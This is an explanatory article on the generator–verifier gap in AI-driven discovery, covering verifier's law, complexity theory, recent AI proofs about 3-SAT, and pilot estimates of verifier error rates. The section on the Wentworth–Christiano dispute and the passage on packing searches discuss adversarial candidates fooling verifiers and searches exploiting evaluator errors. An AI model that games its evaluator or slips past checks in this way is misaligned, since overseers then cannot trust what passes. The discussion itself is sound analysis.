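# The generator–verifier gap as a limit on automated discovery

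## The claim that search advances where checking is cheap

The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a good solution to a problem and how hard it is to recognise one. The term is used in research on automated discovery, in which a computer proposes many candidate solutions to an open problem (proofs, programs, geometric arrangements, materials) and keeps those that pass a check. Several AI researchers have argued that this gap largely determines where such systems succeed. They argue that automated search advances fastest where checking a candidate is much easier than producing a good one, and stalls elsewhere.

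The argument has become more important in practice as proposals have become easier to generate. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had made ideas almost free to generate and that the bottleneck was now verifying and evaluating them, as reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

### The propose–check–keep loop

An automated discovery system has two parts, a generator and a verifier. The generator, today usually a large language model, proposes candidate solutions. The verifier accepts, rejects or scores each candidate, and can be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a laboratory experiment, another model or a person. The two work in a loop, and the system keeps the candidates that pass or score well. Many systems then feed these back to the generator as starting points for the next round.

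In factoring, for example, the problem might be to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633. A simple generator proposes the primes in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5, and the verifier divides 8,633 by each. The first 23 proposals leave a remainder. The 24th, which is 89, divides exactly and gives 97. Someone given the pair 89 and 97 can confirm it with a single multiplication.

The difference in effort between finding factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. Professional factoring methods are far better than trying primes in order, but the computation they require still grows steeply. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old cryptography challenge. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, this took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor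 running for a day), at an estimated cost of $414,000. The consultant John D. Cook printed the two primes in *New RSA number factored*, and anyone with a computer can check the result in a moment by multiplying them.

In factoring, unlike in many discovery problems, a wrong proposal gives almost no hint of how to improve it. For example, 83 is no closer to being a factor of 8,633 than 2 is, so the loop has nothing worth keeping until it succeeds. If the task is instead to pack shapes into the smallest possible container, the verifier can return the container's size, and the loop can keep a slightly better packing and build on it. A verifier whose score steers a discovery loop in this way is called an evaluator. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, the user typically supplies the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the evaluator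 to the "fitness function" of natural selection.

Verifiers also differ in reliability. An exact verifier, such as multiplying two proposed factors, never accepts a wrong candidate, but a fallible one sometimes does. For example, a test suite passes a program whose bug none of the tests triggers. Numerical comparison is also fallible in principle. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, includes quantities with no known exact formula and checks proposed formulas by high-precision numerical comparison. A wrong formula could match the true value to many decimal places and differ after that, although a long run of matching digits makes this very unlikely.

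### Two different gaps

Writers use "generator–verifier gap" for two quantities that need not move together.

The cost gap is how much less work it takes to check one candidate than to produce a correct one. The benchmark just mentioned uses the term in this sense, for problems whose solutions are hard to produce but efficient to check. The cost gap is enormous for RSA-260, but it can change. Root.cz reports that Lu's engineering made the most expensive stage roughly ten times cheaper than in earlier public work. The final multiplication took as much work as before, so the gap narrowed. The work of checking can change too. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that proving a large number is prime takes a great deal of computation, but the prover can supply a certificate, extra evidence that makes the answer quick to check.

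The accuracy gap is how much better the output becomes when a verifier selects or reweights the generator's candidates. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined it formally. Let J(f) be the average score of the answers that a generator f produces. Now let a verifier g reweight those answers, so that the ones it prefers count for more and the ones it rejects count for less, or for nothing. Then

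gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f).

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and the verifier accepts 50 of them, of which 30 are right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, so the accuracy gap is 20 percentage points. This gap does not measure the resources that checking requires. A common way to exploit it is best-of-n, which draws n candidates and submits the one the verifier scores highest.

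The generator–verifier gap can be wide in computation but absent in accuracy, or the reverse. When a language model guesses the prime factors of a 600-digit number, finding the factors is extremely hard and checking a guess is trivial, but if every guess is wrong, the verifier has nothing to select and accuracy stays at zero. For the sum of two 900-digit numbers, the obvious check is to add them again, which takes as much computation as the first time. Yet if the generator gets half its sums wrong and the verifier is a reliable calculator, selecting the sums that the calculator confirms raises accuracy from 50% to 100%.

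Writers on discovery often infer an accuracy gap from the fact that checking takes less effort than generating. Song and colleagues remark that the accuracy gap is likely to be positive in domains where verification is easier than generation. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but "easier" can mean less effort or greater reliability, and only reliability bears directly on the formula. The distinction matters in the setting they studied, where a language model grades its own answers, because such a check may be quick and still be no more accurate than chance.

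A similar phrase, "verification gap", has a third meaning. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where the makers of AI research systems publish too little evidence for a reviewer to check the systems' claims. This is a disclosure problem that can arise whatever the relative difficulty of checking and solving.

### Wei's verifier's law

The best-known statement of the argument is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published in July 2025 by the AI researcher Jason Wei. It proposes that the ease of training an AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei also predicted that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Verifier's law rests on five conditions.

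1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to the same problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

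Speed and scalability concern the effort of checking, objective truth and low noise concern its accuracy, and continuous reward concerns whether a failed attempt helps with the next one. "Verifiable" in Wei's sense therefore requires much more than checking being far easier than solving. Factoring meets the first four conditions about as well as any task could, but it does not provide continuous reward.

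Wei sorted tasks by how much effort they take to check compared with doing them. Sudoku and crosswords take a long time to solve and almost none to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. (This example is weaker than it looks, since a layperson cannot see whether the site is secure.) For other tasks, checking and doing take about equal effort. Wei's examples are adding 900-digit numbers and writing some data-processing programs, where following another person's code takes as long as writing one's own. Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

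As evidence for the law, Wei observed that most of the benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI had so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also noted, a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. The well-known benchmarks therefore include hardly any hard-to-check tasks, so AI's success on them doesn't show that it would fail on hard-to-check ones. Wei's better argument is about how neural networks learn. They learn most when they can make many small corrections, each based on a clear signal, and quick, reliable checks make such corrections possible.

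The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took a similar view in November 2025, writing that verifiability is the feature of a task that best predicts whether neural networks can learn to do it well (quoted in Willison, 2025). He considered a task suited to training if the system can restart it, attempt it many times and receive a reward.

### Training a model and searching with one

Wei and Karpathy were writing mainly about training, in which the verifier's results change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the aim is a model that does well on problems it has not seen. Discovery often leaves the model unchanged and uses the verifier's results only to select candidate solutions to a single problem. Wei remarked that in discovery the training problem and the test problem are the same, so that fitting one problem too closely, normally a fault in machine learning,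 does no harm.

In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim treats training as a search too, for a policy (a way of answering) that passes the verifier across a whole set of problems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the model keeps training on its own attempts while it works on a single open problem. *CURIO* (2026) builds on this approach and gives the reason for it, which is that a search with a fixed model can put earlier successes into the prompt but doesn't use them to update the model's parameters.

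Wei's conditions should be read less strictly for a search that needs few candidates than for training. Training usually takes a very large number of graded attempts, so a check that takes more than a few seconds is a serious burden. A search that needs fewer candidates can use slower checks. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) ran their search on existing Gemini models, found that thousands of samples were enough, and judged it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on checking a single candidate. At that rate, checking a thousand candidates takes 100,000 hours of computing, which is a lot but within a big company's means. The total computing needed for checking is the amount per check multiplied by the number of candidates, and a better generator lowers that number.

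### Three claims to test separately

The argument that the gap limits discovery combines three claims. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. The speed claim: a wide gap makes progress fast.
2. The stall claim: without a gap, adding search yields little.
3. The ceiling claim: the evaluator sets a ceiling on what search can find.

A problem whose solutions are very easy to check but that still resists a great deal of search would count against the speed claim. Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number, a size widely used for encryption, seems to be such a problem. When rumours spread in late November 2026 that an AI laboratory had managed it, Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* found no public confirmation. A defender of Wei's law can reply that the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". The reply may be correct, but it makes the law hard to refute, because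 any unsolved problem might turn out to be impossible. Wei's position on speed is also ambiguous. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, a version of the post that uses "rule" instead of "law", he says that the rule does not specify how long AI would take to solve a problem. Yet in both versions he forecasts that any solvable problem that meets all five conditions will be solved within a few years. That forecast does not cover factoring, which fails the fifth condition.

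Even if search advances quickly where checking is easy, it doesn't follow that search stalls where checking is hard. Easy checking might be enough for fast progress without being necessary for it. The argument that search does stall is that when each proposal takes years to test, extra proposals only lengthen the queue. Patel gives a historical example in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*. The ancient Athenians rejected Aristarchus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun because it implied that nearby stars should appear to shift position over the year. Astronomers first measured such a shift in 1838, and having more rival theories would not have let them measure it sooner.

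The stall claim is nearly true by definition if it refers to the accuracy gap, since a verifier whose choices are no better than random adds nothing, however many candidates it checks. If it refers to the cost gap, it is a substantive claim that could easily be false. Suppose one candidate in ten is right and each check takes a year of laboratory time. Search is still worthwhile if the answer is worth much more than ten years of that time.

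The ceiling claim has little to do with how easy checking is. A discovery loop looks for the candidate that its evaluator scores highest, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that science done this way can reach only domains that have evaluators. Novikov and colleagues accept this limit for their own system, which leaves out tasks that need experiments by hand. Even where an evaluator exists, the search is limited by what it rewards. In one of Wei's examples, the task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. An evaluator that measures the outer hexagon can guide a search to better packings, but it does not reward noticing that a different question about packings would be more interesting. If the evaluator has an error, such as failing to detect a slight overlap, the search may well end with a packing that exploits it. A search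 that reliably produced valuable results its evaluator did not reward would be evidence against the ceiling claim.

Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria*, written for prospective users of AlphaEvolve, offer a rough test of whether a problem suits automated search. The user must be able to express the problem entirely in code, the space of possible designs must be very large, and a program must be able to score a candidate automatically, typically within a few minutes. The criteria exclude problems with few design choices and problems with linear or convex objectives, which standard solvers generally handle well. Quick checking is therefore not enough to qualify a problem, because the solution must also be hard to find by other means. The criteria help a researcher decide whether to start a search, but predicting how far it will get also requires estimates of how often the generator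 produces a correct candidate, how often the verifier accepts a wrong one, and how closely a high score matches what the researcher wants to know.

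## What complexity theory says about checking and solving

Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, offers the oldest precise comparison of checking with solving. It compares only how much computation each takes, measured by how fast the number of steps grows as a problem gets larger. It usually counts the steps for the hardest case of each size.

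### P, NP and certificates

In this theory an algorithm is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an efficient algorithm can answer. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have short certificates that an efficient algorithm can check. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is an efficient checker V such that, for every input x,

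the answer for x is yes ⇔ V(x, w) accepts for some certificate w,

where the length of w is at most a fixed power of the length of x. V is an exact verifier, because no certificate makes it accept when the answer is no.

The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", with at most three variables in each. The question is whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Such a setting is a certificate, and checking it takes one pass through the list. Another example is deciding whether a round trip through a set of cities fits within a given distance, where the certificate is the trip itself.

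Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP problem is whether the reverse is true or, in the words of Fortnow (2009) in *The Status of the P versus NP Problem*, whether all problems with efficiently verifiable solutions have efficiently computable ones. Most complexity theorists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. 3-SAT and the round-trip question are NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for either would give one for every problem in NP.

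The logician Kurt Gödel asked a version of this question before the classes had names. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann (*Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*), he considered a machine that, given a logical formula and a number n, determines whether the formula has a proof n symbols long. Let φ(n) be the number of steps the machine needs for the formula that takes longest. Gödel asked how slowly φ(n) could grow for the best possible machine. He could show only that it grows at least in proportion to n, and he thought growth in proportion to n or n² quite possible. In that case, he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, except for choosing the axioms. Mathematicians would pick n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought about the problem would be pointless.

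In a 2006 blog post, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson argued that if P equalled NP, creative leaps would have no special value, since finding a solution would be about as easy as recognising one. Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be a Mozart. The argument works well for proofs, which a program can check. For symphonies, it also needs an efficient program that recognises good ones, which P = NP would not provide. P = NP would make search efficient wherever an exact verifier exists, but people would still have to make the verifiers, much as Gödel thought they would still have to supply the axioms.

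### Why a cheap exact verifier is not enough

A problem with 50 true-or-false variables has 2^50 possible settings. A computer that checks a billion settings a second needs 13 days to try them all. For 100 variables it needs about 4×10^13 years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe, although each check takes only about twice as long.

A solver that searches blindly can do no better than check candidates one at a time. Suppose that exactly one of N candidates is correct, that nothing indicates which, and that the verifier returns only "accept" or "reject". Each rejection then rules out one candidate and gives no information about which of the others is correct. Whatever order the solver chooses, its chance of having found the answer after q checks is q/N, and it needs (N + 1)/2 checks on average. Under these conditions, this black-box lower bound applies to every program on an ordinary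 (non-quantum) computer. With n true-or-false variables, N is 2^n.

A solver that reads the clauses can do far better than one that only submits settings to a sealed box. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), the record in August 2026 was a randomised algorithm whose number of steps grows as about 1.307^n. The table shows the running times at a billion steps a second, ignoring the smaller factors that such bounds omit.

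| Variables | Trying every setting | Growth of 1.307^n |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | under a millisecond |
| 100 | 4×10^13 years | 7 minutes |
| 200 | 5×10^43 years | 6 million years |

At 100 variables, the structure of the problem accounts for almost all of the difference between an infeasible search and an easy one. At 200 variables, even the better algorithm is infeasible. Verification is exact and takes equally little compute in both columns, so the verifier's quality cannot explain which of these searches succeed.

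### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that works on any problem with an exact verifier. It searches among programs that might produce a solution and is, in one sense, as fast as any method could be.

1. Write every program as a string of bits, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. Give a program p that is |p| bits long a 2^−|p| share of the computing time. These shares add up to at most one.
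2. In round k, run each program of at most k bits on the problem for 2^(k−|p|) steps.
3. Pass whatever a program prints to the verifier, and count the check among that program's steps.
4. Stop if the verifier accepts. Otherwise start round k + 1, in which every program gets twice as long.

Suppose some program p finds a solution in t steps, including the check. It succeeds by the round k that equals |p| plus log₂ t, rounded up. Round k takes at most 2^k steps in total, and all the rounds up to it take fewer than 2^(k+1). The whole search therefore takes fewer than

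4 · 2^|p| · t

steps, apart from the overhead of running one program inside another. The factor 4 · 2^|p| does not depend on the size of the problem. As problems grow, Levin's search stays within a constant factor of the fastest program for them, even if nobody has ever written that program. If P equals NP, the search already finds certificates in polynomial time.

The constant factor makes the method useless in practice. If the best program is 125 bytes long, about two lines of code, then |p| is 1,000 bits and the factor is about 4×10^301.

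The constant is so large because the search treats all programs of the same length as equally promising. If a generator instead gives the right program a share s of the running time, the bound becomes 4t/s by the same argument. With a share of one in a million, the search takes at most four million times as long as the program alone. A language model that has learned what useful programs look like can be seen as a way to raise s. Levin's theorem does not determine how large s will be for a given problem, and s matters more than the growth rate for an automated search.

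### Where checking is harder than producing

NP contains questions of the form "is there a solution?", but many claims that matter in research have the form "for all". On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. As Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts, anyone with the data could check the length, but proving that no trip was shorter, a claim about all possible trips, took another fourteen months. By June 2003 researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units longer than the shortest. They closed that gap on 20 May 2004, after computation that would have taken one machine about 85 years.

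One shorter trip is enough to refute a claim that a trip is the shortest possible. Questions like this, whose *no* answers have short certificates, form the class coNP. Another example is whether a 3-SAT problem has no solution, since one satisfying setting shows that the answer is no. If P equalled NP, coNP would equal them both. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that some true "for all" claims have no short certificate in any system of proof. A discovery system could therefore have the best possible answer without being able to show that it is the best.

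For other properties, producing an example is easy but recognising one is very hard. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts. If an algorithm H could, one could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of H's answer, so H would be wrong about D. Semiprimes, the products of two primes, are a milder case. Making one takes a single multiplication, but no known way of recognising large ones is generally much faster than factoring them. The semiprime RSA-260 took thousands of GPU-days to factor.

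A candidate that is hard to check on its own is often easy to check when it comes with the right evidence. For example, someone who produced a number by multiplying two primes can supply those primes, which makes the check quick.

| Property | Producing an example | Checking a candidate without evidence | Checking it with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that satisfies a 3-SAT problem | No efficient method known | Quick | Quick |
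| Semiprime | Quick | No efficient method known | Quick, given the two primes |
| Program that halts | Quick | Impossible in general | Quick, given a short proof |
| Shortest round trip | No efficient method known | No efficient method known | No short certificate known in general |

Checking seems harder than producing only when the two tasks are different. The producer can choose any example, however convenient, but the checker must handle every candidate. When both must answer the same question about the same input, checking with a suitable certificate cannot be harder than solving, for the same reason that P is contained in NP.

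### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, two researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), disagreed on the online forum LessWrong about how much these cases matter. Wentworth used the halting problem to argue that verification is not, in general, easier than generation. Christiano replied that the example depends on borderline cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall may be unable to tell whether a pile qualifies if it is only a millionth of an inch over, but can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches the consequences of the standard axioms of arithmetic for a contradiction. They can reject it without working out whether it halts, and ask for one that obviously does.

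Wentworth answered that the main problem was that a verifier has to work on any input, not that some cases are borderline. An adversary will look for inputs that fool both the verifier and the person who relies on it. Wentworth added that everyday experience makes checking look easier than it is, because people tend to delegate the tasks whose results they can check.

Christiano's second reply was that it may be very hard to tell whether software has a security flaw, but it is usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone points it out, which other AI systems could do. Christiano asked for an example of a flaw that was still hard to confirm after being pointed out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so their apparent absence is weak evidence that there are none. As indirect evidence, Wentworth cited juries, which hear each lawyer attack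 the other's case and are still unreliable. Another participant objected that juries may be unreliable for reasons unrelated to their ability to follow an argument.

Christiano's two proposals, sending candidates back and having critics point out flaws, have different strengths. Sending back every candidate that lacks a certificate turns a fallible verifier into an exact one, which an adversary cannot exploit. But this also rejects some correct candidates, such as programs that halt although no short proof shows it. That loss may be small for a mathematician who wants one proved theorem or a chemist who wants one working catalyst. The rule fails if no acceptable certificate exists. A drug developer can ask for a compound that comes with proof of its long-term safety, but no generator can supply that proof before the trials.

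Pointing out a flaw can refute an individual "for all" claim, because the flaw is a certificate that the claim is false. But as another participant in the discussion observed, repeatedly finding and fixing flaws doesn't show that none remain. Suppose half of all submitted programs are flawed and a critic finds a flaw in 90% of the flawed ones. Then one in eleven of the programs it passes is flawed. Passing the critic is good evidence that a program is correct only if the critic would probably have found a flaw had there been one, and Wentworth's point about adversaries applies to that probability.

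An evaluator's mistakes matter in automated discovery even when the generator isn't malicious, because a loop that keeps whatever its evaluator accepts will accumulate them. Wentworth's objection therefore has force wherever the evaluator is fallible, and Christiano's reply is strongest where the generator can supply a certificate. Even then, someone has to check that the certificate concerns the right claim. Eurasia Review points out that a program such as Lean, which checks each step of a formal proof, cannot establish that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

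### How the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed the gap

Until October 2026, the standard assumption about the size of the gap for 3-SAT was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. The record of 1.307^n is about 2^(0.386n). If ETH had been true, researchers might have lowered the 0.386, but never to zero.

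AI models at two companies refuted ETH on the same day. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and that the company checked it in Lean the next day and announced the result on 26 October. Hours after the announcement, Anthropic said that its own model had reached a nearly identical proof, also on 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but still refutes ETH. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, said he felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo said he would have preferred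 a human discoverer who could explain their reasoning.

Both algorithms count all the satisfying settings rather than only deciding whether one exists. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes the algorithm in Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. It first turns the counting problem into a sum over a network in which every node is joined to every other. Each link carries a string of bits, and each node holds a table of numbers indexed by the strings on its links. The algorithm then rewrites the conditions that tie the nodes together as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation when evaluated in its own order. It merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the smaller network. Each additional level squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and lowers the computation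 needed per bit by a constant factor.

The resulting number of steps is 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which contradicts ETH, but it shrinks extremely slowly. Majdoddin estimates that, for general 3-SAT, Anthropic's original bound beats the best earlier algorithms only above about 2^(2.2×10^12) variables. Majdoddin's improvements to the analysis and construction lower this threshold to 2^(8.6×10^9). The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm built on the same grid pattern can beat the earlier ones for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The gap for 3-SAT is therefore smaller than theorists assumed, but only for problems larger than anyone will ever try to solve.

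Much of the theory survives even in the limit. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis from 1990 and shows that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis. Many results that used ETH to show other problems are hard remain valid under it, with a slightly smaller exponent. The new algorithms also don't speed up every hard problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set, two classic problems about networks, among those that benefit. It finds no such gain for several problems whose solutions must form a connected network, because the natural way to express connectedness needs about n log n variables, which cancels the saving.

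*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) uses the methods behind the refutation to show that if a machine can check a problem's solutions in t steps, an algorithm can solve the problem in 2^O(t/√log t) steps. Blind search, which tries every certificate, takes 2^O(t). The result fails if the checker may consult a random black box, so the saving must come from examining how the checker works. The new algorithm helps mainly when checking a certificate takes little longer than reading it. If the certificate has n bits and the check takes n² steps, trying all 2^n certificates is still faster than the new bound.

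The episode is a warning for anyone estimating the gap of a research problem. We usually know how much computation checking takes, because someone has a checker, but we know how much solving takes only from the best method found so far. For 3-SAT, 25 years of effort had made an incorrect lower limit look safe. P versus NP remains open. Aaronson noted that it was missing from the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October, surely not for lack of trying, in a post on the same page as Aaronson (2026), *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*. In November a Claude model proved the analogous separation for algebraic formulas, VP ≠ VNP, but as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, this does not settle the original question.

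### The Unique Games Conjecture and approximate answers

For many NP-complete problems, even a nearly optimal answer is hard to find in the worst case, unless P equals NP. This follows from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of OpenAI's results of 6 October. It matters for discovery systems because they rarely need the best possible answer.

The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns equations of the form

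x_i − x_j = b_ij (mod p),

where arithmetic mod p wraps round after p, as a clock's does after 12. If some assignment satisfies all the equations, finding it is easy: choose a value for one variable and work out the others from it, one equation at a time. Now suppose that the best assignment satisfies only 99% of them. According to the conjecture, as Dana Moshkovitz states it in the abstract on Aaronson's page, for a large enough p it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies even 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

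The result affects many practical problems, including Max-Cut, where the task is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An efficient algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing 88% is now known to be NP-hard. Aaronson explains that for many other optimisation problems, it is also NP-hard to do even slightly better than the approximation from semidefinite programming, a standard method. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found that OpenAI's proof depends on a new error-correcting code, and compared the write-up to the work of someone on psychedelics. Lean could check the proof before human experts understood it.

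The equations are a good test of verifier's law because they meet all five of Wei's conditions: everyone agrees on which assignments are better, counting the satisfied equations is fast, many counts can run at once, the count has no noise, and it ranks all the candidates. Yet unless P equals NP, no efficient search can reliably get from a bad score to even a mediocre one on the hardest cases. A continuous score shows which of two candidates is better, but it doesn't guarantee that a series of small improvements leads to a good one.

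### Typical instances and informed generators

If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves *every* instance of an NP-hard problem, but the instances people care about may be much easier. Researchers found an exact solution to the round trip through Sweden, an instance of an NP-hard problem, even though the number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. Programs for 3-SAT and its relatives often solve very large industrial problems quickly but fail on some much smaller ones. For random 3-SAT problems, the ratio of clauses to variables is often enough to tell whether a solution exists. Almost every problem has a solution when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none does when there are many. The hard problems cluster near the boundary between these two ranges.

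Worst-case theory is also of little use for judging how hard a single question is, because it defines hardness over an infinite family of problems. For any one problem, there is a short program that prints the answer, and the only difficulty is finding out which program it is. The open problems that researchers give to discovery systems are mostly single questions, about one conjecture, one packing or one material. A model was able to find a proof about 3-SAT even though finding proofs is hard in general.

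The length of such a search depends on how much the generator has already learned. If each independent proposal is correct with probability p, the search needs 1/p proposals on average, whatever the size of the space. A blind guesser facing 100 variables has p = 2^−100 when only one setting works. A generator trained on thousands of related problems may have p = 1/1,000 on the same problem, in which case it needs 1,000 checks on average. No theorem gives p for a particular generator and a particular open problem.

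The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses "Optiland" to mean a world in which better computers, optimisation and machine learning bring many of the benefits of P = NP even though P ≠ NP. On 4 November 2026, shortly after the refutation of ETH, the blog by Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) carried a post titled "Another Step Towards Optiland". In Optiland, cryptography remains secure. Cryptographers choose keys at random, so typical instances are as hard as they can make them and experience with old keys does not help with new ones. Most scientific problems do not arise this way. Their solutions tend to resemble earlier ones, and a generator can learn from the resemblance.

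## How to measure the gap for a given problem

A researcher can run a pilot to estimate how often the generator succeeds and how often the verifier errs. In the pilot, an expert or a slower, more reliable test determines the true quality of a small batch of candidates.

1. Write down what counts as a candidate, what the verifier observes and what the true goal is.
2. Record the cost of one proposal and the cost of one check.
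3. Draw a sample from the generator that will run the search, and run the verifier on every candidate.
4. Label each candidate correct or wrong by the true goal, without looking at the verifier's result.
5. Estimate the generator's success rate (the share of its candidates that are correct) and the verifier's true and false acceptance rates.
6. Subtract the success rate from the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The difference is the accuracy gap.

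The first step matters because a verifier usually checks less than the goal requires. A sorting program should put every possible list in order, but a test suite may check its output on only twenty lists. If a team writes down "passes the tests" as its goal, the false acceptance rate is zero by definition, and the pilot cannot reveal bugs that the tests miss.

An open problem has no known solutions, so the pilot needs a stand-in, such as a similar problem solved after the generator's training data ends. Stand-ins tend to be easier than the target, since someone has already solved them, so the success rate measured on them tends to be too high. If none of n candidates is correct, a researcher can conclude only that the success rate is probably below 3/n.

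When a verifier returns a score, the researcher must choose a threshold for acceptance. Choosing it on the same candidates used to measure the error rates makes the verifier look better than it is. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) avoids this by setting the threshold on one group of samples and measuring both acceptance rates on problems outside that group. It also separately examines the problems that the generator solves less than 20% of the time, which most resemble discovery problems.

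### A worked pilot

Suppose a team wants a program that solves an open problem, and uses a recently solved problem as a stand-in. The generator writes 200 programs at 20 cents each. The verifier is a test suite that costs 5 cents per run. An expert then spends six minutes on each program, at $10 per program, to decide whether it is correct for every valid input.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
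| Tests accept | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Tests reject | 2 | 162 | 164 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

These counts give the following estimates, with approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20/200 | 10% | 7–15% |
| True acceptance rate | 18/20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| False acceptance rate | 18/180 | 10% | 6–15% |
| Share of accepted programs that are correct | 18/36 | 50% | 34–66% |

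The accuracy gap is 50 − 10 = 40 percentage points, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 55. The range is this wide because only 20 of the 200 labels bear on the true acceptance rate. Halving its width would take about four times as many candidates. Running the tests again on the same programs would not help, because repeated checks of one candidate are not independent (*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 2026).

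Two of these figures are easy to confuse. The tests accept 10% of the wrong programs, but 50% of the programs they accept are wrong. The second figure is higher because wrong programs are nine times as common as correct ones.

The cost gap depends on which check the team counts as verification. At a 10% success rate, a correct program takes ten proposals on average and costs $2. Running the tests once costs a fortieth of that ($0.05), while one expert reading costs five times as much ($10). The tests are still useful as a filter, because finding a correct program would cost about $102 if the expert read every program, but costs about $23 if the expert reads only those that pass the tests.

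These rates are not a safe guide to a much harder problem. If one program in 10,000 were correct and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the tests would accept about 1,100 wrong programs for each correct one. Even if the tests had accepted none of the 180 wrong programs in the pilot, the true false acceptance rate could be as high as 1.7%, or about 185 wrong programs accepted for each correct one. According to *The Verification Tax* (2026), a test cannot reliably detect an error until the number of samples multiplied by the error rate reaches about one. When correct candidates are very rare, a pilot must therefore include a large number of wrong candidates that have been labeled.

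Once the team has the two acceptance rates, it can estimate the success rate on further candidates without labelling them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction, which in the terms used here is

success rate = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate).

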